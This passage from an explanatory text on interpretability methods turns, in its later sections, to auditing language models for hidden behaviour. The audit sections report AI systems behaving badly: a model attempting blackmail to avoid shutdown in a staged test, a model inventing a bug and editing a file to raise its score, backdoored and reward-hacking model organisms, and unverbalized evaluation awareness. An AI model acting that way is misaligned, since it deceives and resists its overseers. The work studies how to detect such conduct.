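| Both are needed, a × b | 0 | 0 (no change) |

Noising misses parts that can replace each other, and denoising misses parts that work only together. A positive result with either method shows that the swapped activation affects the behaviour, given the state of everything else in that run. If neither method has an effect, the part probably doesn't carry the difference on its own, though it may do so together with others.

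Suppose a researcher takes a head's output at "cars" in the running sentence and puts it into the run for "The secretary near the cars". If "have" is now the more likely verb, the head's output is enough to change the verb. A useful control patches from "The farmers near the cars", which changes the noun but not its number. If this also changes the logit difference greatly, the head carries information other than number, or the swap itself disturbs the model.

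### Steering

Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction to produce a behaviour. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model output the capitals of other states. Success shows that later layers respond to the change as expected, but not that the model normally uses that location for the behaviour.

Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated this with truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier work had trained simple classifiers on the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama, and picked the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch first repeated this edit with 16 random heads. Editing the chosen heads worked far better, which seemed to confirm that they were the right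 location.

They then replaced the simple direction with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as an edit spread over all the heads, but so did editing random ones. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of these had scored well on the original classifier test. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads had come largely from the crudeness of the first edit.

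Testing a claim about where a mechanism is located therefore requires comparing the edit at that location with an equally well-optimised edit elsewhere. Failed steering is also weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, since the steering direction or strength may have been wrong.

### Predicting new behaviour

An account of a mechanism is most convincing when it predicts results that nobody has yet seen, especially errors. Suppose the head ignores "cars" in the running sentence because the key for "cars" encodes that the word follows a preposition. The model should then be worse at ignoring "driver" in "The secretaries who met the driver" than in "The secretaries near the driver", where it follows a preposition. The head should also put more weight on "driver" in the first phrase, and reducing that weight should restore the plural verb.

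A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an account if a simpler rule predicts a different result. The rule "agree with the first noun" predicts the right verb in both sentences, so the errors would favour the account based on prepositions. If the model made no such errors, that account could still be right about the head but wrong about the whole model, which may have other ways to find the subject. The patching results would help to show whether the account is right about the head.

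A successful test supports the account only for the range of inputs it covered. The head that picked out the foreign city in 98% of constructed sentences behaved much less clearly on ordinary text, so the new inputs should include text that the researcher did not write with the hypothesis in mind.

### The case of knowledge neurons

The debate over knowledge neurons shows why these distinctions matter. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons in BERT that express facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They blanked out the answer in a sentence and used integrated gradients to score each of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. For each neuron, they moved the activation from 0 to its actual value and used the probability of the right answer as the target.

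They repeated this with differently worded sentences and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them, about four per fact. Facts about different relations shared almost no neurons. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons picked by activation alone shifted the probability by less than 2%.

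The suppression test is less independent of the attribution scores than it looks. The attribution method varies one neuron at a time, so a neuron's score equals the fall in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, apart from approximation error. Dai and colleagues had therefore selected neurons for their ablation effect before they ablated them. The method would also miss redundant neurons, because in the example with a and b, both score 0.

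Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the output vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are active on the right prompts and can affect the answer. But the edit supplied the new answer, so its success doesn't show that the old one was stored there. The random neurons may have failed because they were inactive on those prompts.

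*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model predicts where an edit to that fact will work. It studied whole layers instead of the neurons Dai studied, and located facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then restores the original activations in selected layers and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. The editing method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer.

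For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little more for other editing methods and for erasing or strengthening a fact, adding at most 3.2%.

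Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact, while editing finds where a change can override it. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the fact was stored at that location, though tracing may still correctly locate the information.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's method to grammar. In BERT, one neuron scored highly for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely before a noun and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but doesn't require them. The neurons therefore seemed to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Suppressing them reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2%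 of cases.

They also used ROME on GPT-2 XL with a sentence very similar to the running example, editing the model to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but it still used "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had changed what follows "The authors" without changing how the model makes verbs agree. Similarly, after an edit that made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

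Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge. Their results count strongly against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact or rule that the rest of the model looks up. They are weaker evidence about what the layers store as a whole, because redundancy would also produce a low reversal rate, and a model might store a fact separately for each direction in which people state it.

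In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the same attribution method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact, and removing the top 20 raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh interprets them as routing neurons that push the output towards common function words, while attention supplies the fact. The increase is surprising because removing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability, though removing 20 at once may have a different effect from removing one. The result covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

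*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. There is good evidence that these layers contribute to recalling facts. But Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, so it is unlikely that four neurons hold a fact.

### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Even a mechanism that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

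(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two versions always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1 in the first version, while both bracketed steps in the second are 0.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then did the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activations they could swap between inputs with exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different placements.

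As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative interpretations than these toy networks did, but nobody can list all its circuits to check.

Chen and colleagues showed that the problem does occur in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit for the name task, then for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both were 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits.

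The test for these circuits was lenient, however, because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared a target of this kind with a stricter one, which required a circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With the stricter target, the smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Stricter tests therefore rule out some alternative circuits, but far from all.

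Circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

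Two circuits that work on each other's inputs may be versions of one mechanism. This answers the objection about connections better than the one about algorithms, because in the XOR network, incompatible algorithms fitted the same activations. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They also warn against keeping every outgoing connection of a selected part, because doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

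Méloux and colleagues raise another possible reply, that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control behaviour well enough for their purpose. This is reasonable if the purpose is to correct agreement errors, but less satisfactory if it is to know what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations that agree on all the tests so far could lead to different predictions there.

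### Statistical controls and random networks

Some findings can appear even when no mechanism produces them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict a review's sentiment from the activations.

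The same arithmetic applies to a search for agreement neurons. If none of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons had anything to do with grammatical number, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 23,000 of them. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these, and checking the remaining neurons on new sentences removes more.

Correcting for chance does not help when a random network contains real information. The network's activations still depend on the input words, so a classifier can succeed, and Heap and colleagues could find readable features in random transformers. Researchers can address this by running the whole analysis on a randomised copy and reporting how much better the trained model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this "a low bar" and suggests closer comparisons, such as a model with one layer randomised or a checkpoint from early in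 training. For agreement, a checkpoint that does not yet choose the right verb would be especially useful, because any neuron that already passes the test at that checkpoint can't be enough to explain the behaviour.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) formally tests whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether every part of them is necessary. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

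### The least evidence for each claim

The table gives a minimum for each kind of claim. All of them apply only to the range of inputs that the tests cover.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "This token mattered" | Replacing it with natural alternatives changes the chosen output, and does so more than replacing other tokens |
| "This neuron responds to X" | A description predicts its activations on new texts, including near misses, and does so better than for an untrained copy of the model |
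| "This neuron represents X" | The evidence for responding to X, and patching the neuron between inputs that differ only in X changes the output as X would, while patching between inputs that share X does not |
| "The model needs this part for Y" | Mean or resampled ablation harms Y more than removing random parts of equal size, and harms unrelated tasks less |
| "The model stores X here" | Tracing finds X here, and edits here work better than equally optimised edits elsewhere and carry over to rewordings and consequences of X |
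| "The model computes Y this way" | Patching each step has the predicted effect, allowing for redundancy, and the account predicts behaviour on new inputs, including errors, better than rival accounts |

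## Using the readings to audit a model

Unlike research on verb agreement, which looks for the mechanism behind a known behaviour, an audit tries to find out whether a model does anything its developers would object to. The simplest methods are to read the model's outputs, question it and search its training data, so internal readings are worth using only if they find things these methods miss. The need for them may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

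### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A neuron that fires on a certain kind of text is already a detector for it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons in open-weight models can find harmful text without further training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their top excerpts, their automatic descriptions and the words the J-lens gives for their outputs, so nobody had to label examples.

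The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them most useful when an auditor can describe what to look for but has few examples of it.

An auditor can also use the same neurons to steer a model. Adding their output vectors by hand changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did, so the auditor can get a steering vector without collecting examples.

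### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

Finetuning starts from an existing model's weights, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared the two versions of each neuron in models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off the behaviour
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broad misbehaviour
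- subliminal learning, where a trait passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data

Researchers used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Finetuning had reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions written for the base model may remain useful after finetuning. In a separate test, most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

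Other ways of comparing models can also detect planted behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of texts by how unusual a suspect model's activations are on them. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group containing the trigger stood out, even from groups that closely resembled it. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings and 1 for a perfect ranking. However, an auditor can find a trigger this way only if the candidate texts include something like it.

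Finding a backdoor is also easier than disabling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

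### Unspoken assessments in the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens, which lists the words an internal vector tends to make a model produce, to transcripts from Anthropic's audits. The best-supported case is a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

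To test whether the suspicion affected behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word pieces such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

| | Intact model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Altering the model showed that the suspicion had been preventing some blackmail. The intact model usually mentioned the suspicion, but its outputs on these prompts could not have revealed this effect. The altered model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds, so the suspicion was not the only restraint. Removing 28 unrelated lens directions would be a useful control to test whether general disturbance to the model has the same effect.

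In the other cases from production models, the evidence is mainly that the lens's words fit the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading the results. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word related to deception. In another session, Opus 4.6 edited a file to raise its performance score, and the lens showed "manipulation". The edit was already visible in the transcript, so the lens added only a possible motive.

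Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models with planted objectives. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they forced the response to begin with "I" and counted words such as "fraud" and "secretly" in the lens readings at that point. The words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a clean one. But they were already common in a version that had been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat, so the words can appear before the behaviour does. On prompts that did not involve coding, the lens showed no signal in any version.

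The other model secretly favoured answers that it believed would exploit biases in the reward models used to train it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 lens words even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without this objective, and the logit lens did not show them either. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

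### A test with a label for every prompt

Case studies can't show how often a reading is right. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a model to measure this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026). A "model organism" is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The symbol therefore labels each prompt by whether the model recognised it as an evaluation. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools fitted to the original model, in which § had no special meaning.

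The tools were ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens words, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that produced § gets a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results just before the model began its reasoning:

| Dataset | Best J-lens score | Anthropic's J-lens score | Best probe | Best activation oracle |
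|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but only with the best of 22 scoring methods. Because that method was picked after seeing the results, the median overstates how well the J-lens would do on new data. Changing the word list lowers the median from 0.717 to 0.531, which is barely above guessing. On BBH, the first word of the prompt, always "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the tools.

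Some of the errors may come from the label. The model produced § on 99.7% of MMLU exam questions but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.2% of a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. The symbol therefore mostly marked prompts that looked like exams, whereas Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail case had recognised a staged situation. Format was not the only influence, however, because the rate fell below 1% on all 14 datasets in that comparison when the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation.

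### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a short text, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which encourages informative descriptions but does not require every statement to be true. The descriptions often contain false details about the input, such as a king who does not appear in it. Broad themes, and claims that recur at several tokens, are more reliable.

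The clearest success was in explaining why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

NLAs also revealed evaluation awareness that the model did not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic. These results support comparisons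 between sets of prompts, but the researchers had no labels for checking whether any one reading was right.

For a full audit, they gave an AI agent different tools and asked it to find the root cause of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model's behaviour. The model had the same kind of planted objective as the one that Gurnee and colleagues tested:

| Tools available to the agent | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
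|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Found the root cause in some runs | No reliable gain |
| Conversation and search of pretraining data | No gain, because search already worked well | No reliable gain |
| Conversation and search of all training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

In the second row, a simpler method was enough. The pretraining data contained fictional documents describing the reward-model biases, and an agent that searched for "reward model" found them almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched the later training stages, which didn't contain the documents. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found, but it helped agents connect them to one cause.

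How much internal tools help also depends on the planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had trained into medical models. Internal tools, including the J-lens, helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias. Bias was also much easier to find through conversation alone in models that mentioned it more often (correlation 0.79). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly reports that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is, so these success rates may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident.

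### What a hit or a blank justifies

In an invented example, a model suspects that 100 of 1,000 prompts are tests, and the lens shows a word such as "fake" on 60 of those 100 and on 180 of the other 900. The AUC is then 0.70, close to the best lens result above.

| | Suspects a test | Doesn't | Share that suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word appears | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Word doesn't appear | 40 | 720 | 5% |

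A hit raises the probability from 10% to 25%, which is a good reason to look closer but a poor basis for a conclusion about one prompt. The next step is to remove the direction, alter the prompt or check the training data, and see whether the result fits the hit.

Even when a word reflects something real in the model, its meaning may be unclear. In one of the Opus 4.6 audits, a tool gave the model a wrong answer, and the model gave the user the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. The lens showed "secret" just after the tool's answer, which suggests deliberate concealment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a very similar case, where the correct sum was 491 and the tool returned 492. Their NLA mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out 491 and drew on that more strongly than on the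 tool's result. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

A blank reading is weak evidence because a reading can miss a concept for several reasons. The concept may have no single-token name, or the reading may come from the wrong layer. The NLA that exposed the planted objective read a layer just before the middle of Haiku 3.5, while NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that J-lens readings in late layers collapse towards the model's output. The reading may also come from the wrong token. In the blackmail test, the 50-token NLA sample showed less awareness than the model stated openly. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not use the J-lens directions at all.

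Failing to find a signal is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same tool has clearly detected it where it was expected. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the J-lens to check whether models treat a false statement in the prompt as false. In the original model, words related to falsity appeared in the readings much more often than usual. In a model trained to accept such statements, these words appeared no more often than they did for true statements. The first result shows that the lens can detect disbelief. But the lens was fitted to the original model, so the later training might have moved the signal somewhere the lens does not measure.

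Planted-behaviour tests need the same kind of check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a set of models with documented hidden behaviours, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. The paper's finetuning method worked on all seven. If an auditing tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the planted behaviour may be too weak to detect.

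### When to train a classifier

A trained classifier is the better choice when the behaviour is already known, labelled examples exist and there is a lot of text to check. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The probes are efficient enough to monitor models in real time. In such cases, reading lens words or NLA descriptions for every response would be slower and probably less accurate.

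A probe needs testing on labelled text from the setting where it will run, including harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones. One of the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested scored 0.931 on BBH but 0.477 on WildChat, slightly worse than guessing, so anyone who had checked it only on BBH would have trusted it. When auditors don't yet know what behaviour to look for, neuron comparisons, the J-lens and NLAs can suggest one. The cases these methods turn up can serve as the first labelled examples once someone has confirmed them.
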